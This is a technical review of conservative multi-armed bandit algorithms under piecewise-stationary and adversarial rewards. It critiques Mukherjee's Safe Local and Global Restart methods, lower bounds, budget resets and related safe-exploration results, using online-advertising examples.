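Safe Local Restart (SLR) cannot detect this. The ad on display hasn't changed, so its clicks look normal. The detector scans the default arm's rewards, but it needs new ones to find a change, and neither the forced-exploration schedule nor the rule that picks the UCB arm ever selects the default. After the initial pull, the learner plays the default arm only when its estimated budget is negative.

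With the formula from Lemma 5 and δ = 1/10,000, the learner in a run of 10,000 rounds needs about 1,400 default pulls before it can show the other ad indefinitely. Suppose the default's mean rises after those 1,400 pulls and 1,000 showings of the other ad. The two budgets then change as follows.

| Round | True budget | Estimated budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400, when the default improves | 272 | 6 |
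| about 3,280 | 0 | 39 |
| 10,000, end of the run | −2,084 | about 500 |

When the change occurs, the estimate is far below the true budget, as it should be. This caution does not keep the learner above the floor, because the estimate keeps rising while the true budget falls. As the estimate rises, the learner has less reason to play the one arm that would correct the error. By the end, it has earned 4,720 clicks, below the floor of 6,804.

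It is unclear whether Mukherjee's definition of local changes covers this case. Equation 2 counts every round in which any arm's mean changes, including the default's. But the definition of a local changepoint refers only to the alternatives, so read literally, it excludes a change in the default alone. That reading conflicts with the introduction, where Mukherjee says that the default's value may change over time, and with the proof of the SLR bound, which has a separate sum over the default arm's changes.

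Even the strict reading wouldn't guarantee the floor. If a rarely shown alternative changes in the same round as the default, that round counts as a local changepoint under either reading. At one forced pull every 164 rounds, as in the earlier example with five alternatives, 170 pulls would take about 28,000 rounds, so a run of 10,000 rounds would end long before the alarm.

The delay formula for SLR divides by the square of the default arm's shift, so it gives an infinite delay if the default stays the same at a changepoint. Mukherjee's simulation of local changes holds the default's mean at 0.35 throughout, so the formula can't usefully predict the delay there. The simulation also can't show what happens when the default improves.

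SGR is safer because all arms change together, so the ad on display should eventually reveal the change. But the ad's reward may change by much less than the default's. Suppose the default again rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while the ad on display moves from 0.5 to 0.6. After 1,000 earlier pulls, the ad's interval from those pulls extends 0.16 from its centre, so a shift of 0.1 can never trigger an alarm. After 10,000 earlier pulls, an alarm is possible but takes about 11,100 more pulls. Each of these loses 0.21, for a total of about 2,330, slightly more than the 2,300 that the earlier pulls had added.

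### Resetting the budget or carrying it over

If the true budget is positive at an alarm, the reset to zero only discards surplus. If it is negative, the reset erases the record of a shortfall that the company still has. Suppose an alarm comes when the learner is 100 clicks below the floor and the default's mean is 0.9. Each default pull recovers 0.09 clicks, so making up the shortfall would take about 1,100 pulls. But after the reset, the learner counts from zero and uses any new surplus for exploration, so the total can stay below the floor for the rest of the run. The reset replaces a floor on the total since round 1 with a separate floor for each stretch between alarms. The separate floors guarantee the original one only if each stretch, including its blind interval, ends without a shortfall.

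Carrying the budget over, which Mukherjee suggests for practical use, can be less safe than resetting it. At the end of the run in the table, the learner would carry over a credit of about 500 when it has a debt of 2,084. Resetting to zero would at least remove the false credit.

The reset also tends to send the learner back to the default arm. In SLR, an alarm on another ad erases that ad's data. The ad then becomes the UCB arm with a lower confidence bound of zero and fails the budget test, so the learner plays the default until it has built up enough budget for a trial. Those pulls could reveal a rise in the default's reward that the learner had missed. If the learner had carried over a large false credit, it would keep exploring instead.

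The learner could soundly carry the budget over by recalculating it after each alarm. It has a record of the clicks, but the floor is harder to recalculate because the learner doesn't know when the default improved. The change may have come at any time after the last default pull that still belongs to the old data, so a cautious learner has to use the new, higher mean for every round since that pull. If the pull was 1,000 rounds before the actual change, a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 would add an unnecessary 540 to the estimated debt. More frequent default pulls would narrow this window.

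### Playing the default arm on schedule

The simplest way to fix SLR is to include the default arm in the forced-exploration schedule. These pulls don't need a budget test, because playing the default always adds α times its current mean to the true budget. Their only downside is added regret.

Adding the default to the existing schedule keeps the learner collecting data on it, but too slowly. In the two-ad example, the schedule reserves about 3% of rounds for forced pulls, so the default ad would get one every 65 rounds. The detector needs about 120 new default pulls to notice a rise from 0.3 to 0.9. That would take almost 8,000 rounds, but only 7,600 are left.

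To detect the change before the true budget runs out, the learner would have to show the default ad to about one visitor in seven. Each of these showings adds 0.2 to the regret before the change, so a million visitors without a change would add about 28,600, and the total grows in proportion to T. SLR's schedule avoids this by making forced pulls rarer in longer runs, which helps the regret bound but lengthens the blind interval.

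The learner could instead adjust the schedule to its budget, waiting longer between default pulls when its surplus is large. A proof would have to limit how fast these waits grow, because the estimated budget keeps increasing after a missed rise in the default's reward, and the schedule would then space out the default pulls when the learner needs them most.

### Holding a reserve

The learner could also keep a reserve large enough to cover the worst losses between a change and its detection, instead of exploring whenever its budget is non-negative. It would play the default arm whenever the estimated budget fell below this reserve.

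Suppose the blind interval lasts n rounds, the learner earns nothing in that time, and the default's mean stays at μ₀. The floor rises by n(1 − α)μ₀, and each default pull adds αμ₀, so the reserve takes

n(1 − α)/α

default pulls, whatever μ₀ is. With 170 blind rounds and α = 0.1, this is 1,530. With SGR's 470 rounds it is 4,230, and with 170 rounds and α = 0.01 it is 16,830. If the default's optimality gap is 0.1, the 1,530 pulls add 153 to the regret for each change that uses up the reserve. This is affordable in a long run with few changes.

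A learner with a good ad also needs fewer default pulls. The ad with a mean of 0.8 added 0.26 to the budget each round, so it would have built up the reserve of 92 in about 350 showings. A learner that carries its surplus over can keep an unused reserve for the next change, while one that resets its budget has to rebuild the reserve after every alarm.

The reserve has to be larger if the default action's mean reward can rise. At a mean of 0.3, each default pull adds 0.03 to the reserve. If the mean then rises to 0.9, each round before the change is detected can reduce the reserve by up to 0.81, so covering 170 such rounds requires 4,590 earlier default pulls.

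The length of the blind interval is the hardest part to set. Smaller shifts lose less per round, but they take so much longer to detect that the total loss is larger. Suppose an ad earns exactly what the floor requires, has a very long record, and then gets worse. With confidence intervals of 3.68/√N, a drop of 0.4 loses about 34 in total reward before the alarm, a drop of 0.1 about 135, and a drop of 0.05 about 271. No fixed reserve covers every possible shift in a run of unlimited length. Setting the reserve requires knowing the smallest shift to guard against, or at least how long the run will last.

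It also needs a reliable limit on the detection delay. In the earlier example with a million visitors, Mukherjee's formula gave a delay of about 670,000 rounds, and building a reserve to cover that many rounds would take six million default pulls. A useful guarantee would need a much tighter bound on the delay and a proof, which is still missing, that the alarm goes off at all.

None of this is necessary for changes in the default if the learner can find out the default's mean without playing it. Kazerouni and colleagues start by assuming that the default's expected reward can differ from round to round but that the learner knows it. In the two-ad example, such a learner would immediately see the floor's rate of increase go from 0.27 to 0.81 and could return to the default ad while it still had most of its 272 clicks of credit. A company might get such information by running the default ad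 on a second website with similar visitors, but if it has only one website, it can measure the default only by showing it.

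## Lower bounds: what no algorithm can avoid

The regret bounds so far are upper bounds, which limit how much a particular algorithm can lose. A better algorithm might lose less. A lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. For each one, there is at least one environment (a set of mean rewards and changes) in which its expected regret is at least the stated amount, though it may lose much less in other environments.

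### How two similar environments yield a bound

Suppose the default ad has a known mean of 0.5, and the company has one new ad whose mean is either 0.49 or 0.51. It takes about 1,250 showings of the new ad for the clicks to give much evidence of which it is. If the mean is 0.49, those showings add 12.5 to the regret. If the mean is 0.51, a learner that skips them and keeps showing the default has a regret of 10,000 over a million rounds. Without those showings, the learner can't reliably tell the two cases apart, so it can't avoid both losses.

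Telling means of 0.5 − Δ and 0.5 + Δ apart takes about 1/(8Δ²) showings, which add 1/(8Δ) to the regret. Failing to tell them apart adds ΔT. As Δ shrinks, the first amount rises and the second falls, and they are equal at about 0.35√T. So any learner has regret of order √T in one of the two environments. Formal proofs measure the evidence with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence that one observation gives for telling two distributions apart.

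### What the floor costs

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 9 extends this argument to K alternatives and a floor. It assumes normally distributed noise with variance 1, and a default mean μ₀ that isn't too close to 0 or 1. If a learner meets the floor in every environment, then in some environment its expected regret is at least the larger of

K / ((16e + 8)αμ₀) and √(KT) / √(16e + 8).

Here e is 2.718…, so 16e + 8 is about 51.5. For a million visitors, five alternatives, α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the two values are 1.9 and 312. The floor therefore raises this bound only when α is below about 0.0006. At α = 0.0001, the first value is 1,942. The theorem requires the floor to hold only in expectation, so the bound also applies to algorithms that satisfy the stricter versions.

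The proof starts from an environment in which the default arm is best and every alternative is worse by Δ. It then considers K variants, in each of which one alternative is better than the default by Δ. In the starting environment, all regret comes from playing the alternatives, so a learner that meets the floor can lose at most αμ₀T, which is 50 clicks at α = 0.0001. Finding out whether an alternative has improved takes at least 1/(4Δ²) pulls, each of which loses Δ, so checking all K alternatives loses at least K/(4Δ). At Δ = 0.025, that is 400 pulls per ad and 50 clicks in total, which is the whole allowance. The learner can't reliably find smaller improvements, and missing an improvement of 0.025 for the whole run would lose 25,000 clicks. The constants in the proof reduce the guaranteed loss to 1,942 clicks.

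### What changes cost

Without a floor, the standard lower bound for G changes comes from giving the learner a new problem in each segment. Suk and Kpotufe sketch the argument and trace it to Auer's work of 2002 and to Auer and colleagues' of 2019. If the segments are equally long and unrelated, the regret in each is of order √(KT/(G + 1)), which adds up to

√(K(G + 1)T).

With the constant from Wu and colleagues' theorem, this is about 700 for four changes. Telling the learner when each change happens wouldn't help, because it would still have to find the new best arm. So this bound accounts only for relearning, not for detecting the changes.

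Garivier and Moulines (2008) show in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that a learner with low regret when rewards stay fixed can have high regret when they change. They divide the run into equal periods, pick one at random, and make an inferior arm the best during that period only. A learner that rarely tries this arm will probably miss the improvement. They prove that regret with the change is at least of order T divided by the regret without the change. If a learner's regret is only about log T when nothing changes, as with UCB, its regret with the change is at least of order T/log T. No learner can keep both regrets below order √T. The construction has only two breakpoints, the start and end of the improvement, so it doesn't show how regret grows with G.

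Neither of these arguments involves alarms, and neither does Zhang's trade-off between monitoring and regret, since its rewards have no noise. In an example with a million rounds, five alternatives trail the best arm by 0.4, and one of them may rise to beat it by 0.4. If the learner accepts a regret of only 100 when nothing changes, Zhang's formula gives a regret of about 8,700 for the worst change, ignoring constants, all of it from checking the alternatives too rarely.

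Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, do study alarms. Their learner can choose which arm to observe, but the probability of an alarm before round m must be at most δ when nothing changes. For a change at the start of the run, the expected detection delay is then at least the smaller of

ln(1/δ) / (20D) and m/2,

where D is the largest KL divergence between any arm's rewards before and after the change. The largest one matters because the learner can watch the arm that reveals the most. The m/2 is there because an alarm that always went off at round m would meet the requirement.

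The constant 20 makes the bound weak in practice. If the most revealing ad's click rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and δ is 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 1.2 rounds. In the earlier example with the same shift, the generalised likelihood ratio test took 56 pulls at its recommended threshold.

### Mukherjee's bound for one change

Mukherjee combines these results into a lower bound for a run with one global change at round T/2. The preprint states it as two cases. For a very small α, expected regret is at least

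K / ((16e + 8)αμ₀,min) + log T / (αμ₀,min),

and for a larger α it is at least

√(KT) / √(32e + 16) + log T / (αμ₀,min).

As before, μ₀,min is the default arm's lowest mean in any segment. The proof has three steps:

1. Apply Wu and colleagues' theorem separately to each half of the run.
2. Take Gopalan and colleagues' lower bound on the delay, multiply it by the smallest changepoint gap, and add the result to the regret from the two halves.
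3. Set that gap to αμ₀,min, δ to 1/T and m to T.

The last step produces log T/(αμ₀,min). Some of the problems are easy to repair. Gopalan and colleagues' bound contains the largest divergence of any arm, so the proof should use the largest changepoint gap, not the smallest. If one ad shifts by 0.4 and another by 0.01, the smallest gap gives a delay of about 13,800 rounds for a million visitors, and the largest gives about 9. Mukherjee could avoid this discrepancy by choosing an environment in which all the shifts are similar. The quoted delay bound also assumes that the change happens in the first round, but Gopalan and colleagues have a version for later changes.

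In each round before it notices a change, a learner loses the optimality gap of the arm it is playing, so multiplying the delay by the changepoint gap doesn't give its regret. If every ad's click rate rises by 0.1, the best ad stays the best, and the learner loses nothing by not noticing. In the earlier example of a global change that is hard to detect, the learner loses 0.31 a round, although the click rate of the ad on display has shifted by only 0.01. The proof needs an environment in which a shift of a given size also creates an optimality gap of about that size. Such environments exist, but the proof doesn't construct one.

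**The false-alarm limit.** Low regret doesn't obviously require a false-alarm probability of 1/T. Some bandit learners, such as sliding-window UCB, have no change detector and never raise alarms. A learner with a detector can raise some false alarms and still keep its regret low, since each one only makes it relearn the arms.

In some cases, though, low regret has a similar effect. Suppose ad A has a mean of 0.6 and ad B has a mean of 0.5, and A may fall to 0.4 halfway through a million rounds. A learner with low regret must keep showing A if it doesn't fall and mostly stop showing it if it does. Its choices in the second half therefore act as a test for the change. If its expected regret is at most 1,000 either way, the test gives the wrong answer with a probability of at most 4%. The reasoning in Wu and colleagues' proof then implies that the learner must show A at least 36 times on average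 after the fall, losing at least 3.6 clicks on average. (A very small shift in B would make the change formally global without affecting the argument much.) If the learner's regret is of order √T, the probability of a wrong answer is of order 1/√T, and the required number of showings still grows logarithmically, like half of log T.

The repaired argument doesn't use the floor, so its lower bound on regret, of order log T divided by the gap, applies to learners with and without one. Mukherjee's bound contains αμ₀,min only because the proof sets the gap to that value. With α = 0.1 and μ₀,min = 0.5, the gap is 0.05 and the printed term is 276 for a million visitors. With the same floor and a gap of 0.01, it would be 1,382. The term comes from the difficulty of detecting small changes, so it isn't evidence that the safety constraint adds regret at each change.

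The last step also drops the m/2 from the delay bound, along with a constant factor of 10. With the gap set to αμ₀,min, the delay term should be the smaller of log T/(10αμ₀,min) and αμ₀,minT/2. For five alternatives, the second is smaller whenever α is small enough for the theorem's first case to apply. At α = 0.0005, the second is 125, while the printed term is about 55,000. At α = 0.00002, the printed term is about 1.4 million, but a learner can lose at most 1 per round, or 1 million over a million rounds. The theorem as printed therefore can't be true for very small α.

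### How far the bounds match

Mukherjee describes the result as the first matching lower bounds for this setting. According to the paper, the regret bound for Safe Global Restart (SGR) matches the lower bound for one change, up to a factor of K√(log T), which is about 19 for K = 5 alternatives and T = 1 million visitors. The paper gives the same factor for Safe Local Restart (SLR), but the main term of SLR's printed regret bound differs from the lower bound by a factor of only √(log T).

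With more changes, the upper bounds grow in proportion to G, and the standard lower bound grows with √(G + 1). The table compares the main terms for the same example, without constants. The upper bounds come from Mukherjee's corollary as printed.

| Changes | SGR, upper bound | SLR, upper bound | Lower bound without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,600 | 8,300 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 166,000 | 33,200 | 5,000 |
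| 25 | 1,040,000 | 208,000 | 11,400 |

With 25 changes, SGR's bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it is vacuous. Mukherjee's lower bound covers only one change, so it can't show whether growth in proportion to G is necessary. Algorithms without a reward floor already achieve √G growth up to logarithmic factors, so changes alone don't make growth in proportion to G necessary.

The upper and lower bounds both contain a log T/(αμ₀,min) term, but it has a different source in each. In the upper bound, it comes from the default pulls that build up enough reward to allow exploration. In the lower bound, it comes from the regret incurred while detecting a shift of αμ₀,min. The terms match because the lower bound's changepoint gap is chosen to be that size. The two results also describe different environments. In this example, the corollary sets every gap to about 0.008, while the lower bound sets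 the changepoint gap to 0.05 at α = 0.1.

### Paying for safety once or at every change

Applying Wu and colleagues' theorem to the second half of the run assumes that the learner enters it with no surplus reward above the floor. The printed bound includes the extra regret from the floor for only one half, so it doesn't count that regret twice. A proof that this regret recurs at every change would have to count it again each time, and surplus from earlier rounds can make that invalid.

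With α = 0.0005, a default mean of 0.5, and 500,000 rounds in the second half, a learner that starts that half with no credit has an exploration allowance of 125 clicks. The floor then forces a regret of at least 388 in some environment, compared with a bound of 220 without a floor. Credit from the first half adds to the allowance. Repeating the proof with a larger allowance shows that 95 clicks of credit are enough to lower the floor's bound to 220, at which point the floor no longer raises the overall bound. The learner could have earned that credit by showing an ad with a mean of 0.6 to about 1,000 visitors in the first half.

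If no ad beats the default, credit builds up much more slowly. At 0.00025 per default pull, earning 95 clicks of credit takes about 380,000 of the first half's 500,000 rounds, and trying worse ads in that half reduces the credit earned. With a stricter floor, even playing only the default isn't enough. At α = 0.0001, doing so would halve the floor's figure from 1,942 to 971, still far above 220.

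Zhang's trade-off provides an example of a cost that does come with the change, although the paper itself has no floor. Let the default ad have a mean of 0.5 and let five alternatives have means of 0.1, one of which may rise to 0.9. There is no noise, and the learner knows all the starting means. Until something changes, the default is the best ad, so the floor limits the learner's regret to αμ₀T. Writing r for the regret without a change and g for the gap of 0.4, Zhang proves that the worst-case regret with one change is at least

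g²K(T − 1) / (8(r + gK)).

For a million visitors and α = 0.0005, r can be at most 250, so the learner must lose at least 397 in the worst case. Without a floor, Zhang's proof shows only that the loss must be at least about 75. Even though the learner already knew everything about the first segment, the floor increased the loss from the change by limiting how often the learner could check the alternatives. If the learner had started with a surplus of 2,000 clicks, the formula would give 44, and the floor would no longer raise the bound.

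So a strict floor can increase the regret caused by a change when the learner has little surplus. Neither Zhang's proof nor Mukherjee's shows that this can happen at every change when there are many. A learner that finds a better arm in one segment can use the extra reward to explore in the next, so a proof of the repeated effect would have to construct environments that keep preventing this.

The amount that Mukherjee's upper bounds add for each change may therefore come from resetting the budget to zero after each alarm. Suppose a million visitors arrive in five equal segments. In each segment, the default has a mean of 0.5, one ad has a mean of 0.6 and the other four have means of 0.2, with α = 0.1. If the learner knows the default's mean, Wu and colleagues' proof shows that exploration can appear to take at most about 7,000 clicks out of the budget in one segment. After a reset, the learner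 has to cover this by pulling the default, which adds 0.05 clicks to the budget each time, so the proof allows up to about 140,000 default pulls in every segment.

A learner that keeps its credit can carry its surplus into the next segment. Showing the 0.6 ad for most of a 200,000-round segment earns a surplus of nearly 30,000, or about 25,000 after subtracting the margin for uncertainty. That is more than three times what the next segment could require, so the learner would need default pulls only in the first of the two segments.

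This works only if the surplus is real, and an undetected change can make the learner overestimate it. When segments are short or no ad clearly beats the default, the learner may have little surplus to carry over and may have to build it up again after each change.

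## Guarantees that do not rely on finding changepoints

A learner that relies on estimates can miss a change and count a surplus it doesn't have. Wu and colleagues also designed a rule for adversarial rewards that uses no estimates. In this setting, each alternative's reward can take any value between 0 and 1 in any round. An imagined opponent sets the rewards and knows the learner's method, but can't predict its random choices. This setting covers every pattern of changepoints, as well as steady drift.

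### Counting what the learner has earned

The learner runs any standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. Before each round t, it computes

(total reward received so far) − (1 − α)μ₀t.

If the result is at least zero, the learner follows the algorithm. Otherwise it plays the default arm, and the algorithm skips that round. GenCB uses the same test, which allows for a reward of zero from the next pull.

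This removes the blind interval for the arms the learner plays. In the earlier example of an ad whose mean falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the learner has a budget of 260, and each showing reduces it by 0.14. The lost clicks lower the total immediately, so even if the bandit algorithm never reacted to the drop, the learner would return to the default ad after about 1,860 showings, with its total still above the floor.

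Wu and colleagues' Theorem 7 applies to any base algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − δ, keeps its regret below some bound R(t) in all rounds t at once. The safe version of that algorithm then has regret of at most t₀ + R(T), where t₀ is the last round in which αμ₀t ≤ R(t) + μ₀.

The proof starts from the last round, τ, in which the learner falls back on the default arm. Each earlier default pull earned μ₀, and in the other rounds the base algorithm trailed the default by at most R(τ) in total. The learner's total reward before round τ is therefore at least μ₀(τ − 1) − R(τ). But the learner fell back because this total was below (1 − α)μ₀τ. Both can hold only if τ is at most t₀. The bound then allows for a loss of 1 in each of the first t₀ rounds.

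If R(t) is about √(Kt), t₀ is about K/(αμ₀)². For five alternatives, α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, that is 2,000 rounds, compared with a cost of 100 for Conservative UCB under fixed means. Corollary 8 gives the full bound for an algorithm that Gergely Neu published in 2015:

7√(KT log K) log(4T²/δ) + (49K log K/(αμ₀)²) log²(4T²/δ).

With a million visitors and δ = 1/T, the second term is about 290 million, so the formula is useful only for showing how the loss grows.

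Wu and colleagues leave open whether the square in (αμ₀)² is necessary. The square also appears in the number of default pulls under fixed means when the default arm is nearly optimal. Those pulls add almost no regret, but the adversarial proof bounds the regret of each by the maximum. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an algorithm for adversarial rewards that avoids the square up to logarithms, but it doesn't keep the total reward above the floor throughout the run. If the extra regret is unavoidable, it probably comes from enforcing the floor in every round.

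The rule makes the strong assumption that the default arm gives the same known reward every time. If the reward rises unnoticed, the calculated floor will be too low, as it is for Mukherjee's algorithms.

A learner could stay above the floor if it knew an upper limit u on the default's reward. When it plays the default, it sees the reward and can add α times that amount to the budget. When it plays anything else, it would assume that the floor rises by (1 − α)u. The tighter the limit, the more often the learner can play other actions. For example, with α = 0.1, a default mean of 0.5 and a best ad with a mean of 0.6, each showing of the best ad adds an average of 0.06 to the calculated budget if u = 0.6. If u = 1, each showing subtracts an average of 0.3, so the learner can show the best ad to only about one visitor in seven, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

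Theorem 7 also measures regret against one fixed arm instead of the currently best one, but the proof doesn't depend on this choice. Suppose the base algorithm's dynamic regret after t rounds is at most about √(K(G + 1)t), the rate that AdSwitch achieves up to logarithms. The same steps would limit the safe version's dynamic regret to about

√(K(G + 1)T) + K(G + 1)/(αμ₀)²,

which is 5,000 plus 10,000 for a million visitors and four changes. The base algorithm's guarantee would have to hold in every round with high probability. It would also have to allow for changes whose timing depends on past rewards, because the learner skips rounds when its budget is low.

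### Constant loss against a baseline

A fractional floor allows a large loss over a long run. With α = 0.1 and a default mean of 0.5, the learner can finish a million rounds 50,000 clicks behind the default. A stricter aim in some papers is to keep the expected loss against a baseline below a constant, however long the run is.

Lattimore proved that this is incompatible with low regret if the baseline is a single arm. If a learner's expected loss against the default is at most B for all possible means, then its worst-case regret against some other arm is at least of order KT/B. The reasoning is the same as in Wu and colleagues' lower bound, with B as the exploration allowance. The learner can't reliably find improvements smaller than about K/B, and missing one of about that size for T rounds adds about KT/B to its regret.

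The table applies this formula to a million visitors and five alternatives, without constants.

| Allowed loss against the default | Regret forced against another arm |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (the floor with α = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.5) | 100 |
| 2,236 | 2,236 |
| 100 | 50,000 |
| 14 (about log T) | 360,000 |

The first row equals K/(αμ₀), the regret due to the floor in Wu and colleagues' lower bound. If B is constant, the forced regret is proportional to T. Lattimore's constants make the figures much smaller, but an allowed loss of 1 still forces a regret of about 11,000.

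The difficulty comes from seeing only the chosen arm's reward. When the learner can see every option's reward, as an investor can see how every share performed, including those not bought, *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows how to keep the loss against any fixed baseline to order log² T, with regret of about √T against the best option.

Bandit algorithms can avoid Lattimore's result if the baseline tries every arm. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider et al., 2025) assumes that the baseline picks each arm with probability at least q. Following the baseline then produces data on all the arms without adding regret against it. The main application is games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the safe strategy already mixes all the moves, so a player can risk a constant loss while learning to exploit a weak opponent.

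Their algorithm adapts a method called phased aggression:

1. In each round, the learner follows an ordinary adversarial algorithm with probability w and the baseline otherwise. At first w is 1/R, where R is a limit on the ordinary algorithm's regret.
2. It estimates how every arm would have done by dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that arm.
3. When these estimates put the baseline more than 2R behind the best fixed arm, the learner doubles w and restarts the ordinary algorithm.

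In the first phase, the learner can lose at most about wR = 1 against the baseline. If the phase ends, the baseline is more than 2R behind the best arm, while the ordinary algorithm is at most R behind it. The algorithm has therefore beaten the baseline by at least R, and the learner, which followed the algorithm with probability w, has gained at least 1. The learner can lose at most about 2 in the next phase and 4 in the one after that. The gains from completed phases always offset all but 1 of the possible loss in the current phase, so the expected loss against the baseline never exceeds 1.

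Müller and colleagues' regret bound against the best fixed arm is √T/q up to logarithms, while their lower bound is √(T/q). *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, May 2026) closed this gap with an algorithm that reaches √(T/q), again up to logarithms. Suppose a company's baseline shows the default ad to 95% of a million visitors (T = 1,000,000) and each of five other ads to 1% (q = 0.01). The older bound is then about 100,000 and the newer one about 10,000.

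Prudent-Banker also allows for delayed rewards, such as a purchase made days after someone saw an ad. Missing results, like undetected changes, can hide how the learner is doing, so the algorithm waits for stronger evidence before it moves away from the baseline, with an extra margin of order √D/q, where D is the sum of all the delays. Its loss against the baseline is then of order 1 + log D instead of a constant. In a test with 100 arms and rewards that changed across 500 blocks, this loss stayed bounded with and without delays. However, Hu and colleagues built the test's baseline with hindsight, giving about 90% of its weight to the arm that turned out best overall, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary baselines.

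A mixed baseline can also enforce the fractional floor on average. The baseline plays the default arm with probability 1 − α and each of the K alternatives with probability α/K. Because rewards can't be negative, its expected reward in every round is at least (1 − α) times the default's, even if the default's mean changes and the learner doesn't detect it. If a learner's expected total reward is never more than 1 below this baseline's, it is never more than 1 below the floor. The learner's regret against the best fixed arm is of order √(KT/α), or about 7,100 for a million visitors, five alternatives and α = 0.1. Without a floor it would be about 2,200.

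*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* allows a larger loss, of order log T, but proves the limit for every run length, which the learner need not know in advance. The same reasoning shows that the expected total reward is at most a logarithmic amount below the floor at every point in the run. This protects against an unnoticed rise in the default's reward, which neither Mukherjee's algorithms nor Wu and colleagues' rule can do. But the guarantee covers only the average over runs, so individual runs can end far below the floor. The regret bounds also still compare the learner with one fixed arm.

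### A floor in every single round

When every attempt has to be safe, surplus reward from earlier attempts can't make up for a bad one. For example, a single fall can damage a robot that has walked well all week. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the expected reward of every episode, such as one walk from start to finish, to stay above a fixed level. Their algorithm, StepMix, blends the baseline policy with a more ambitious one, giving the ambitious policy as much weight as the evidence allows. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, the learner starts by making random changes to the baseline action that are small enough to keep each action safe. Both guarantees are for an environment that doesn't change.

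With ads, the learner can blend by choosing at random. At α = 0.1, it can show an untested ad with 10% probability, because the expected reward is at least 90% of the default's even if nobody clicks on the new ad. To go above 10%, it needs evidence that the ad is good.

A change can make that evidence useless. Suppose the default ad has a mean of 0.5 and the learner shows everyone an ad with a mean of 0.6. If that ad's mean drops to 0.4, the learner breaks the rule in the very next round, and no detector can prevent this because the learner hasn't yet seen a reward at the new mean. If any alternative can drop to zero without warning, a learner that must never break the rule can show the alternatives with at most 10% probability in any round. If the 0.6 ad never changes, this learner loses at least 0.09 clicks per round on average compared with always showing that ad, or 90,000 clicks over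 a million visitors.

A useful guarantee for single rounds must therefore either assume limits on the changes or allow some violations. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) assumes that the constraints change slowly and achieves zero violations in online learning.

How slow the changes must be depends on the noise. Suppose an ad's mean can move by at most v per round and the learner averages the ad's last n rewards. With confidence intervals of 3.68/√n, it needs a safety margin of about 3.68/√n + vn/2, where the second term allows for older rewards being out of date. For v = 0.0001, the best choice of n gives a margin of about 0.17. The 0.6 ad is only 0.15 above the required 0.45, so the learner couldn't safely show it to everyone. For v = 0.000001, the margin is about 0.04, so the learner could safely show the ad to everyone.

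In *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, Das, Radji and colleagues (2026) consider a group of farmers who try out treatments over several seasons. Every recommendation should have an expected reward of at least a fixed share of the baseline's, but some violations are tolerated. If d features describe the treatments, the expected number of violations is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. Conditions can drift from season to season, but in this model the drift changes only the noise, not each treatment's average effect.

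This condition is less restrictive if every farm has a control plot, because the learner can use the difference in yield between the treated plot and the control. A drought that lowers both yields by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover changes that turn a good fertiliser into a bad one, the kind that makes piecewise-stationary bandits difficult.

### Staying above a fixed threshold

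A company may need to earn a fixed amount per visitor to cover its rent, whatever the default ad would have earned. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) study this aim in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*. Their measure, satisficing regret, adds up how far the chosen arm's mean falls below a threshold S in each round. Means above S count as zero shortfall, so a good round can't make up for a bad one. They assume that in every segment at least one arm has a mean above S, but the learner doesn't know which.

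If the means never change, the learner can keep this regret below a constant that doesn't depend on T. It might seem that L segments should cost L times as much, and they would if the learner knew when to restart. Zhang and colleagues proved in March 2026 that without this knowledge the best achievable rate is of order L log T. A single changepoint is enough to make the regret grow with the length of the run. For two arms with means of S + Δ and S − Δ that swap at every changepoint, the lower bound is of order

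L log(Δ²T/L)/Δ.

With Δ = 0.1, one changepoint and a million visitors, this is about 170, ignoring constants. Making the run ten times longer adds about 46.

The proof divides the run into n short windows, any of which could contain the swap. Whatever the learner does, someone with its complete record can usually tell afterwards which window contained the swap. The record must therefore contain information of order log n, and n grows almost in proportion to T.

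Zhang and colleagues then show how much regret the learner must incur to get this information. One reward provides at most 4Δ² times the probability that the arm being played is currently the bad one, so a learner that is almost certain to be playing the good arm learns almost nothing about the swap. Gathering log n in total takes at least about log n/(4Δ²) pulls of a bad arm, and each pull adds Δ to the regret. When there are several changepoints, they reveal the times of the others after the run and apply the argument to each one separately, so the regret from each adds up.

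Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm reaches the L log T rate. It stays with one arm until the average of that arm's most recent rewards, over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, is clearly below S. It then tries the arms in turn until one is clearly above S. The algorithm doesn't look for changes that leave the current arm above S, because they need no response.

The lower bound matters when the default ad may fall below the threshold S. It doesn't apply to a company that knows its default will stay above S, because showing only that ad causes no shortfall. Constant regret is possible again if some arm stays above S throughout, even if the company doesn't know which one, and no arm drops from above S to below it. Increases in reward are then harmless, even increases in the default ad's reward, which are dangerous under a fractional floor.

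## Simulations and tests on recorded data

In a simulation, the experimenter sets every arm's mean and so can calculate the true budget in every round, which a company can never do. Simulations could therefore test whether an algorithm stays above the floor after a change, which Mukherjee's theorems don't cover. However, Wu and colleagues and Mukherjee both used their simulations to measure regret.

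### Fixed rewards

Wu and colleagues simulated a default arm with a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative with a mean of 0.6 and three with means of 0.4. In one experiment they ran 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. In the other they kept α at 0.1 and varied the number of rounds. Each point in their plots is an average of about 4,000 runs.

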